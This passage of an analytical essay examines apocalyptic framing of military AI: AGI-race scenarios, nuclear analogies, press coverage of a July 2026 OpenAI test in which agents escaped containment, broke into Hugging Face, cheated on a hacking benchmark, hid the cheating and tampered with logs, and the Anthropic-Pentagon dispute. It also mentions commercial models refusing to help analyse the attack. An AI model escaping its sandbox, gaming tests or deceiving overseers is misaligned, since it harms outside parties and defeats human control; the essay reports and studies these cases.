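Zweibelson opens with a short story. In May 2030 an American AGI persuades the government to give it control of national defence. Within twelve hours its Chinese counterpart treats this as a threat, and the two systems destroy each other invisibly. People survive, but nearly all advanced technology stops working, which returns them to seventeenth-century conditions. He calls this a "phantasmal war", which people cannot perceive or understand while it is happening. In another version, the population of Taiwan abruptly loses the will to resist China, apart from the 20 per cent or so who rarely use computers or social media.

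Armed forces increasingly treat such stories as expertise, according to *The Seers and the Guards* (2026), a conference paper on military fiction in the United States and Western Europe. But every event in Zweibelson's stories is an assumption, including the most important one, a government's decision to hand over its defences.

Zweibelson's stories also fit his chosen philosophy of war poorly, because nobody in them fights a last battle that puts the world right. Neither side in his 2030 war knows who won. In his closing story, 27 national leaders promise that people will keep control of a shared AI defence system, and a week later it locks its operators out. The stories read like arguments for another philosophy Rapoport described, the cataclysmic, which sees war as similar to a fire or an epidemic that harms everyone and that sensible people try to prevent. Zweibelson nevertheless draws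 from them a strategy for winning.

### Winning a race in order to survive

Zweibelson's strategy assumes that AGI is coming, that nobody can stop it everywhere, and that the first country to have it will gain an advantage no arsenal can offset. He argues that if that country is China, its government may use AGI to obliterate all opposition, because he sees Chinese Communism as a belief in final victory. He concludes that the United States must get there first, and by a comfortable margin. Following Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, he thinks a lead of three to six months might be too short, while one or two years would leave time to reduce the risks. He recommends export controls on chips, sanctions, strict secrecy and data centres on American soil.

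The claim about lasting advantage is open to doubt. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin. AGI could be different because a system that improves itself might keep widening a country's lead, but no state has yet gained a lead this way.

The "race to AGI" between the United States and China may also be partly a story. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military* summarizes an argument by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that Western commentators have largely created the race, and that it could become real because people act on it. In public, Chinese officials talk more about modernizing the economy and preventing an arms race in military AI than about a race to AGI. These statements are weak evidence, since a government that meant to win might say the same things. What China builds and buys would be stronger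 evidence.

Zweibelson concedes a great deal to critics of an AI race. He writes that fear of a Chinese victory could drive democracies to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and that the winner may have won a "ring-side ticket to its own destruction", because defeating a rival would not protect it from the AI. He also warns that a country about to lose might launch its nuclear weapons while it still could.

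A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Two equally matched countries can each develop AGI carefully, with a 5 per cent chance of losing control of it, or in a rush, with a 30 per cent chance. If only one rushes, it finishes first; otherwise each has an even chance of finishing first. If the first country to finish keeps control of its AGI, it gets 100 points and its rival gets 20. If it loses control, both get 0. The table shows one country's average score. The second and third columns of results each change one number.

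| What the countries do | Original numbers | Rival's victory worth 60 | Rushing has a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 57 | 76 | 57 |
| It rushes, rival is careful | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| It is careful, rival rushes | 14 | 42 | 10 |
| Both rush | 42 | 56 | 30 |

With the original numbers, a country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush and get 42 points, although both could have had 57 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, on which Rapoport ran experiments for years. With either of the other sets of numbers, a country does best by being careful as long as its rival is careful too, so an agreement could hold if each side could check on the other.

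Two groups talk about the apocalypse but recommend opposite policies. One describes an enemy's victory as the end of everything, which makes the original numbers seem right. The other warns that a hurried project will probably escape control, which makes the last column seem right.

People can also accept more risk once they believe they are in a race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes weakened risk thresholds for AI as a self-fulfilling prophecy. It cites the safety goals that American regulators set in 1983, under which an accident at a nuclear power station should add no more than a thousandth to its neighbours' existing risk of sudden accidental death. Even the careful countries in the table run a far higher risk than such a regulator would allow.

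### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Almost everyone in this debate compares AI to nuclear weapons, but for different purposes. Zweibelson, again following Aschenbrenner, likens current AI to the atomic bombs of 1945 and AGI to the hydrogen bomb. The US Department of Energy has advertised AI as the next Manhattan Project, which implies victory. A group of Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, drew the opposite lesson and asked nuclear-armed states to keep people in control of their weapons, allow more time for decisions, and require at least two people to agree to any use of nuclear force.

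*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model for military AI. One reason it gives is that both technologies pose existential risks, but this is the point in dispute. Another is that people who work on AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, which makes the comparison easy to teach but doesn't show that it is accurate.

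Nuclear weapons and AI differ in ways that matter for policy. As Zweibelson points out, a nuclear weapon never adopts a new purpose or turns on its owner. Inspectors can count missiles and track uranium, but a trained model is harder to track because a thief can copy it onto a few hard drives. Training one does take large data centres and specialized chips, which Zweibelson thinks other countries might be able to detect. There is also less evidence about what an AGI would do. Keller, in *Fabulously, Textually, Artificially*, recalls that the philosopher Jacques Derrida called nuclear war "fabulously textual" in 1984, because people could only imagine it or talk about it. This is true of a full nuclear war, but physicists had at least measured the effects of a single bomb, and there are no such measurements for an AGI.

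Baldus and Ferl (2026), in *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, studied how apocalyptic language affects regulation. They compared high-level official documents from the CCW talks on autonomous weapons and the meetings of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. People in these debates portray both autonomous and nuclear weapons either as catastrophically powerful or as indispensable to national survival and international order.

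Baldus and Ferl identify two imaginaries in both debates, exceptionalism and control, which are fairly easy to combine. A government can call an exceptional weapon too dangerous to ignore and too important to give up, and if it is confident of control, it can keep the weapon and promise to manage it. Baldus and Ferl conclude that officials increasingly favour managing risks and preventing the spread of weapons over disarmament or a preemptive ban.

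That is a good description of the Geneva talks, where several military powers are willing to discuss human judgement but resist binding rules. It is less clear how much of this the imaginaries explain. A government that wants to keep a weapon has reason to prefer risk management however the weapon is described, and official documents rarely show whether the description or the preference came first. Catastrophic language has also helped to produce a ban. Campaigners and governments spent years stressing the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear weapons, and in 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty prohibiting them, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

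The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues that managing risk need not come at the expense of disarmament. States can eventually eliminate a stockpile of warheads, but AI is already part of intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, so nobody can abolish it in the same way. Longer decision times and better crisis communications would reduce the danger while negotiators work on disarmament. This is reasonable for the short term, but the worry behind Baldus and Ferl's finding is that the short term may last for decades, as it has with nuclear weapons.

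A year after the extinction statement, Stanford researchers likened AI to nuclear winter in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, so people could starve in countries that no bomb had hit. The harm would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. The researchers see something similar in AI-generated disinformation and fake media, which are already damaging public trust. They objected to treating AI like the sudden blast of a nuclear attack, because they thought such all-or-nothing thinking had made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

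The comparison suits gradual harms and gives governments something to do now. It suits loss of control less well, because an AI system that escaped its developers might do great damage quickly. The comparison also remains apocalyptic, since Carl Sagan warned that human extinction was possible when he and his colleagues published their calculations on nuclear winter in 1983.

### When fear led to arms control

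In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue that governments tend to regulate a technology once people see an extreme risk in it, and that fear of nuclear catastrophe won public support for arms control. They rely on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can agree more easily on the evils they must avoid than on the goods they want. Someone who imagines the worst result of a choice therefore learns what is worth protecting. Kritski and Almeida say they are worried about weapons that people use without effective oversight, not machines that decide to exterminate humanity.

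History partly supports them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and within ten months they had agreed on a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so the crisis probably helped them finish it. The two countries kept testing underground, and the world's nuclear arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. Fear had led the governments to regulate the weapons but keep them, much as Baldus and Ferl would expect.

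Kritski and Almeida also cite the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. Fear of the weapons did not prevent this, because the treaty provided for no inspections.

Ronald Reagan's fear of nuclear war led him to pursue both missile defence and disarmament. In March 1983 he announced a programme, later nicknamed "Star Wars", that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete by shooting them down. That October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. In 1986 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Reagan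 would not confine work on missile defences to the laboratory. A year later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Gorbachev later said that knowing about nuclear winter had been a strong incentive for him, though the failing Soviet economy was also a concern.

*The Day After* counts against Schwarz's premise that apocalyptic talk closes debate, because the film started an argument that anyone could follow. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983, and the network then aired a live discussion in which Sagan argued with Henry Kissinger and the conservative writer William F. Buckley. Other scientists tested Sagan's climate calculations, and some found a much milder cooling.

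Her premise holds better where the evidence is secret or the deadline is very short. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Ordinary voters could not check the claim, and the gap turned out to be in America's favour. Zweibelson's proposals would create similar conditions, because he considers secrecy essential and says there will be only one chance to get the strategy right.

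The history of nuclear weapons also gives some support to her premise about violence. In a speech in August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". President Truman's administration disowned the speech. Zweibelson writes that AGI may be the only emerging threat that could justify a nuclear first strike in the eyes of some societies, though he does not recommend one. But fear of nuclear war has also restrained leaders. Zweibelson cites the view that nuclear-armed states will accept smaller defeats rather than risk escalation.

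Scientists such as Sagan did gain authority by warning of apocalypse. They used it mostly to ask for limits on governments, including their own, and published calculations that rivals could challenge. Schwarz's suspicion seems better founded when those giving the warning also sell the remedy, as defence companies do.

The nuclear agreements that fear helped to produce have not lasted well. Zakaria writes in *The quiet collapse of global nuclear stability* that treaties and habits of restraint kept the arsenals in check for much of the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The film *Dr. Strangelove* uses the same basic idea. An enemy may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war, but a machine that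 retaliates automatically removes both that doubt and the leader's chance to stop.

Few leaders seem eager to let AI control nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, any proposal to let AI make nuclear decisions would cause a public outcry in a democracy, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to give up such power. In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of them, since neither wanted to hand the decision over, and it came with no means of verification. American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, but Kritski and Almeida judge that neither government is prepared to slow down, because each fears that restraint would help the other.

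## The OpenAI intrusion of July 2026 and the name "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Within days the Associated Press (AP) was calling July 22 "Skynet Day", after the computer network in *The Terminator*. Unlike Colonel Hamilton's imaginary rogue drone, this incident really happened, and both companies published accounts of it. But the nickname gave it the wrong date and left out OpenAI's own mistakes.

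### What happened, and when

To measure how well its models could attack computer systems, OpenAI ran them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit software weaknesses. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' usual safeguards against hacking for the test and had tried to keep the models off the open internet. They reached it anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to get them.

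OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives the fullest chronology. The intrusion began on July 10 and spread through Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of July 11 and 12. Hugging Face disclosed it on Thursday, July 16, before anyone knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on their own network on July 19, connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and announced the connection on Tuesday, July 21.

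Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Some 1,200 of them joined a message board that agents had improvised, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

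### One news story and its headlines

In the comments under the disclosure on Hugging Face's website, one reader called the attack "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another thought it was more like the third film. The AP's July 23 report, which Broadband Breakfast published as *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026), mentioned science fiction in its first sentence but did not name a film.

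Three days later, in the AP article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) called "Skynet Day" "the new shorthand for July 22, 2026". They did not say who had coined the name or quote anyone using it. They may have picked it up on social media, but the article gives little evidence that many people were using it.

Other outlets then made the name look more established. *Fortune* ran the same article as *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), with a headline that dropped "for some" and "so-called" and described "Skynet Day" as "now shorthand" for the incident. At the start of August, The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper, shortened the headline to *‘Skynet Day’* (2026). Someone who searched for the phrase that week would have found several headlines and could easily have missed that they all belonged to the same article.

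July 22 is an odd date to choose, since the break-in had happened about ten days earlier and OpenAI had disclosed its part the day before. Most people probably heard the news on July 22. But the AP described it as the day when AI had acted in ways its creators did not anticipate, which sounds like the date of the attack. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of AI incidents, and the AI-generated summary in its *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) gives July 22 as the date the system escaped and hacked Hugging Face.

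The name also imitates the films' "Judgment Day", August 29, 1997, when Skynet becomes self-aware and attacks. Unlike Skynet's awakening, the real events don't fit a single date well, because OpenAI's agents had been finding ways around their restrictions since May.

### The film and the incident side by side

| Feature | *The Terminator* and its 1991 sequel | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | To run America's strategic defence | To show, in a company's test, how well models can hack |
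| Self-awareness | Skynet becomes self-aware and then attacks | OpenAI explains the behaviour by training and weak safeguards |
| Hostility to people | Skynet judges humanity a threat and tries to exterminate it | The agents were looking for answers to a test |
| Deaths | Three billion | None reported |
| Human response | Officials try to switch Skynet off, and it launches the missiles | Hugging Face removes the intruders, and OpenAI stops the tests and locks the main model away |

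OpenAI's models had no military role and controlled no missiles. But the company had deliberately set them to attack software with some safeguards off, which made them closer to a weapon than an ordinary chatbot is. The comparison with a defence computer is therefore less far-fetched on this point than on the others in the table.

The film is least helpful for understanding the incident when it attributes Skynet's behaviour to self-awareness, whereas OpenAI gives a fairly detailed explanation of what its agents did. During training, the main model had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of its tools, and the training process had then reinforced this kind of cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents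 discussed on their message board. Hamilton's story illustrated the same fault, a score that rewards the wrong behaviour.

The agents showed no sign of wanting to harm anyone, and breaking into another company gained them nothing. Most of them already had the correct answers through cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked how a model had found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

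Still, they acted against the people in charge of them. Painter testified that they spent days trying to conceal their cheating and tried to interfere with logs. A system that scores well by cheating has a reason to deceive whoever is looking for cheats, even if it hates nobody. This is the most useful point to come out of the comparison with Skynet, and researchers had predicted it.

Skynet is a single mind with one plan, whereas the July intrusion involved many agents that did not all work together. Nearly nine in ten agents never joined the message board, and those that did sometimes blocked one another's work. A few read the messages, described the attack as unethical and took no further part. Some tried to stop others from moving private data. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face seemed outside its task, then carried on when another agent posted "GO".

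Unlike the humans in the film, OpenAI's staff could stop the agents when they tried, so July was at most a brief or partial loss of control. The agents operated unchecked for days because nobody who understood what was happening was watching. Yet in late May one OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the tests resumed after security staff repaired the damage.

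The nickname draws attention away from that record. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that the normal ChatGPT set-up could make such break-ins over a hundred times rarer. Ann Dooms, a professor in Brussels, argued in a column republished by her university, VUB, that treating the agents as if they were people shields "serious technical blunders" from scrutiny. The films do show the people behind the machine, including a contractor, Cyberdyne, and an engineer who is appalled to learn what his work will lead to, but the name "Skynet Day" refers only to the machine.

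Readers may instead underestimate the incident because nobody died and a few stolen datasets look trivial compared with three billion deaths.

Like the films, the AP's article also mixes the two dangers. Kellman and Bahr acknowledge that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", but they then discuss Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, and General Selva's "Terminator conundrum". They quote James Cameron, who said in 2023 that "the weaponization of AI is the biggest danger".

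### Warning shot, engineering failure or hype

Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". Researchers who had warned of such events for years mostly agreed. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, who said the danger had often been "dismissed as science fiction" and called the incident a clear warning shot. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also called it a warning shot and concluded that companies should stop making their models smarter.

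The July intrusion may have been only the first that the public heard about. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had entered outside companies' systems without permission. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, explains that OpenAI's models broke out by exploiting an unknown software flaw, while an outside vendor had mistakenly given Anthropic's models internet access. The OpenAI intrusion was therefore more serious than the Anthropic cases.

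"Warning shot" is a more accurate description. Outside a laboratory exercise, capable systems had now pursued a goal their developers did not intend and worked around the barriers meant to contain them, which are two steps in the argument about loss of control. The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Hugging Face's staff detected the agents and removed them within days, and nobody knows how much more capable a system would have to be before that became impossible. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels. That is a judgement about a trend, which a single incident can only partly support.

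Others saw mainly bad engineering. Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that there was no "rogue" agent, because such systems are built to get around restrictions and break into servers in this test, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer security expert Alan Woodward told *Scientific American*. In *Fortune*, Sridhar Iyer of the security company Versa called for controls that sit outside the model and work "regardless of what the model was instructed to do".

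Leading commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company used a freely downloadable Chinese model instead. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, saw no cause for panic, partly because the abilities that help a model attack also help it defend.

The engineering explanation is right about OpenAI's carelessness but incomplete. OpenAI had built its models to hack the targets in the test, which did not include Hugging Face. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized and then continued. Either a better-behaved model or a properly sealed test environment would have prevented the intrusion. People who emphasize one failure over the other mainly disagree about which will be easier to prevent as models improve.

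Some sceptics suspected a sales pitch, as critics of the 2023 statement had. Thickstun pointed out that OpenAI needed to raise money before a planned stock market debut. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that the most revealing part of the affair was that OpenAI presented it as something other than negligence. But OpenAI did not make up the intrusion, which Hugging Face had reported five days earlier without knowing who was behind it. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run, which would be a costly step to take just for publicity. The security writer Schneier (2026) gets the balance about right in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, where he calls the intrusion a major security failure that the company turned into a publicity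 opportunity, but with real implications.

Others think people should worry less about Terminators altogether. Steven Greenhut makes this case in a September 2026 newspaper column, the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*. He was responding to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He argues that every technology has good and bad sides, and he doubts that legislators who struggle to modernize a motor vehicle department's computers could control systems that mystify their own creators.

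Greenhut's doubts about regulators deserve an answer, since clumsy rules can protect large companies without preventing any harm. But those doubts are about the remedy and don't show that the danger is small. If even the developers don't understand these systems, that is no reason to worry less. Greenhut cites a British count of 1,664 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, which he says reads like the scene before Skynet becomes self-aware. Most of those incidents were probably less serious than the July intrusion, since one of his examples is an AI that inserted fake messages from its user to simulate consent.

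### What officials called it

The politicians who responded most prominently did not use the nickname. On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), cites the intrusion and repeatedly uses the word "rogue", but mentions neither Skynet nor the Terminator. On July 30 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter that called the incident a "warning shot" and asked President Trump to act. The day before, Trump had told a reporter, "We’re looking at controls," and added that he did not want to fall behind China.

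Senator Bernie Sanders used the most apocalyptic language. In a letter to three technology executives on August 10, Sanders (2026) wrote of "potentially cataclysmic results" and quoted the head of the CIA, who had compared AI models to "a doomsday device". Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in September. At the end of that month he chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI". Liu's account of the hearing quotes four senators and five witnesses, and none of them mentions a film in the quoted remarks.

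Officials may have used the nickname elsewhere, but it apparently played little part in their formal case for action. They had good reason to avoid it, because a joke about Skynet makes a bill easier to dismiss. The word "rogue" has some of the same connotations but is less overt. It suggests a creature that has turned on its keepers, and senators can use it without having to defend a comparison to a film.

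Writers who covered the bill brought up *The Terminator* themselves and, as in Geneva, both sides of an argument could use the same film. Yona's legal news item, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, opens with the Terminator franchise. The headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) suggests that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a Whim".

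Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) found that the posted draft of the bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's first public statement. Neither the film nor the intrusion produced the bill, but the intrusion gave its sponsors a timely example.

Some details of the attack also changed in later coverage. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, each a single step taken by the agents. *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) called these "more than 17,000 cyberattacks".

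### Experiments on fiction as a template

For "Scary Robots" (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain. When asked what AI was, 25 per cent said robots. The researchers then described eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, in which AI makes life easier or longer, caused more excitement than concern. The survey shows what many readers probably had in mind when they saw a headline about a rogue AI, but it can't show that films caused the concern.

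Fiction can also make a machine less frightening. In a field experiment published in 2015, Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people meet Telenoid, a humanlike robot that many find unsettling. Beforehand, some participants read a short science fiction story, some read a factual leaflet about the robot, and the rest read nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. Mara and Appel think the story helped people make sense of something strange. The sample was small and the robot harmless, but the result suggests that a story's effect depends on its plot, and that facts alone may not be as reassuring.

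The political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris found a more worrying effect in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), which reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, meaning stories about oppressive future societies. In the first, they randomly assigned Americans to three groups. One read an excerpt from *The Hunger Games*, in which a young woman rebels against a brutal government, and watched scenes from the film. The second did the same with *Divergent*, a similar series, and the third saw no fiction. Participants in the fiction groups were about eight percentage points more likely to say that radical acts such as violent protest and armed rebellion could be justified.

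To test whether on-screen violence explained this, Jones and Paris showed some participants in the second experiment violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* car-chase films, which did not have the same effect. The third experiment compared *The Hunger Games* with news coverage of anti-government protests in Thailand, including clashes with police. The fiction again made participants more willing to justify radical action, but the news did not. Critics of the genre had expected it to reduce people's trust in government and their sense that they could influence politics, but neither fell among the participants.

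Jones and Paris measured opinions soon after people had read and watched the material, so the effect may have faded within days. Agreeing that violence can be justified is also very different from committing it, and their stories were about tyrants rather than machines. The closest parallel in *Terminator 2* is Sarah Connor's attempt to kill the engineer, but she breaks down before she can do it, and a viewer could conclude from the scene either that such violence is justified or that it is not.

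It is therefore uncertain whether calling the July intrusion "Skynet Day" made anyone more afraid or more willing to accept drastic measures. The earlier survey on the label "killer robots" found no general effect, but its participants read only a phrase, whereas Jones and Paris gave theirs a whole story with characters. The AP's article falls somewhere in between because it retells the plot at length. A fair test would give one group that article and another group the same facts without references to the film, then ask both what had happened at Hugging Face, how dangerous it was and what governments should do.

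## The 2026 dispute in Washington over who defines the danger

In February 2026, months before the OpenAI intrusion, the US government declared the American AI company Anthropic a risk to national security. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. By December, two courts had disagreed about whether the government could do this, and the president had renamed AI. Members of Congress had also proposed several new regulators, and a group of nonprofits had asked a court to stop the most advanced AI development.

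### Two exceptions in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms had always ruled out the two uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms, because it can't see what the military types into Claude and can't alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it.

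In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract. His spokesman, Sean Parnell, called this "a simple, commonsense request" in a statement that Common Dreams quoted.

A contract that allows every lawful use would probably let the Pentagon do much of what Anthropic objected to. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, as the Geneva talks show, and the Pentagon's directive on them is a policy that a secretary can rewrite. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble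 them into a picture of anybody's life.

Amodei wanted to delay fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was too unreliable for them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to help the Pentagon improve the technology. Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, wants a treaty. Some of Amodei's admirers assumed his objection was broader than it was. Common Dreams quoted one who praised him for defending "two very basic and obvious principles", one of them a rejection of autonomous killing.

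### From a deadline to a blacklist

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until five o'clock on Friday, February 27, to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a danger while also treating its product as essential. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either exception.

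About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off Claude.

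The Pentagon's written justification is a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated three days after these announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it dealt with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memo, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here."

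Hegseth's announcement was a nearly textbook securitizing move. The law let him take an exceptional measure, excluding Anthropic without the prior hearing that a contractor normally gets. Federal agencies accepted his claim at once, but judges were harder to persuade.

### Two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on the designation under the older law. Congress wrote that law in 2010 for cases in which "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do this, and undisputed evidence that it had no access to models already in use. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully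 punished the company for criticizing them, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The other case concerned a 2018 law and went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

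According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought that Anthropic's refusal made the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's law blog post *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) sums up the holding in its title. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

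Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted, and Michael's memo contains support for either view, since he complains in it about both the contract terms and the press. Lin's finding on sabotage is the firmer part of her ruling, because the government did not contest the evidence for it. The majority in Washington was more concerned with what happens when a supplier says no. The dispute was over the penalty. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could use another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

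On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges have widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors unsure what might trigger it.

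The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably grant it, because the court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling stops the government from extending the ban to civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

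### What each side said it was protecting

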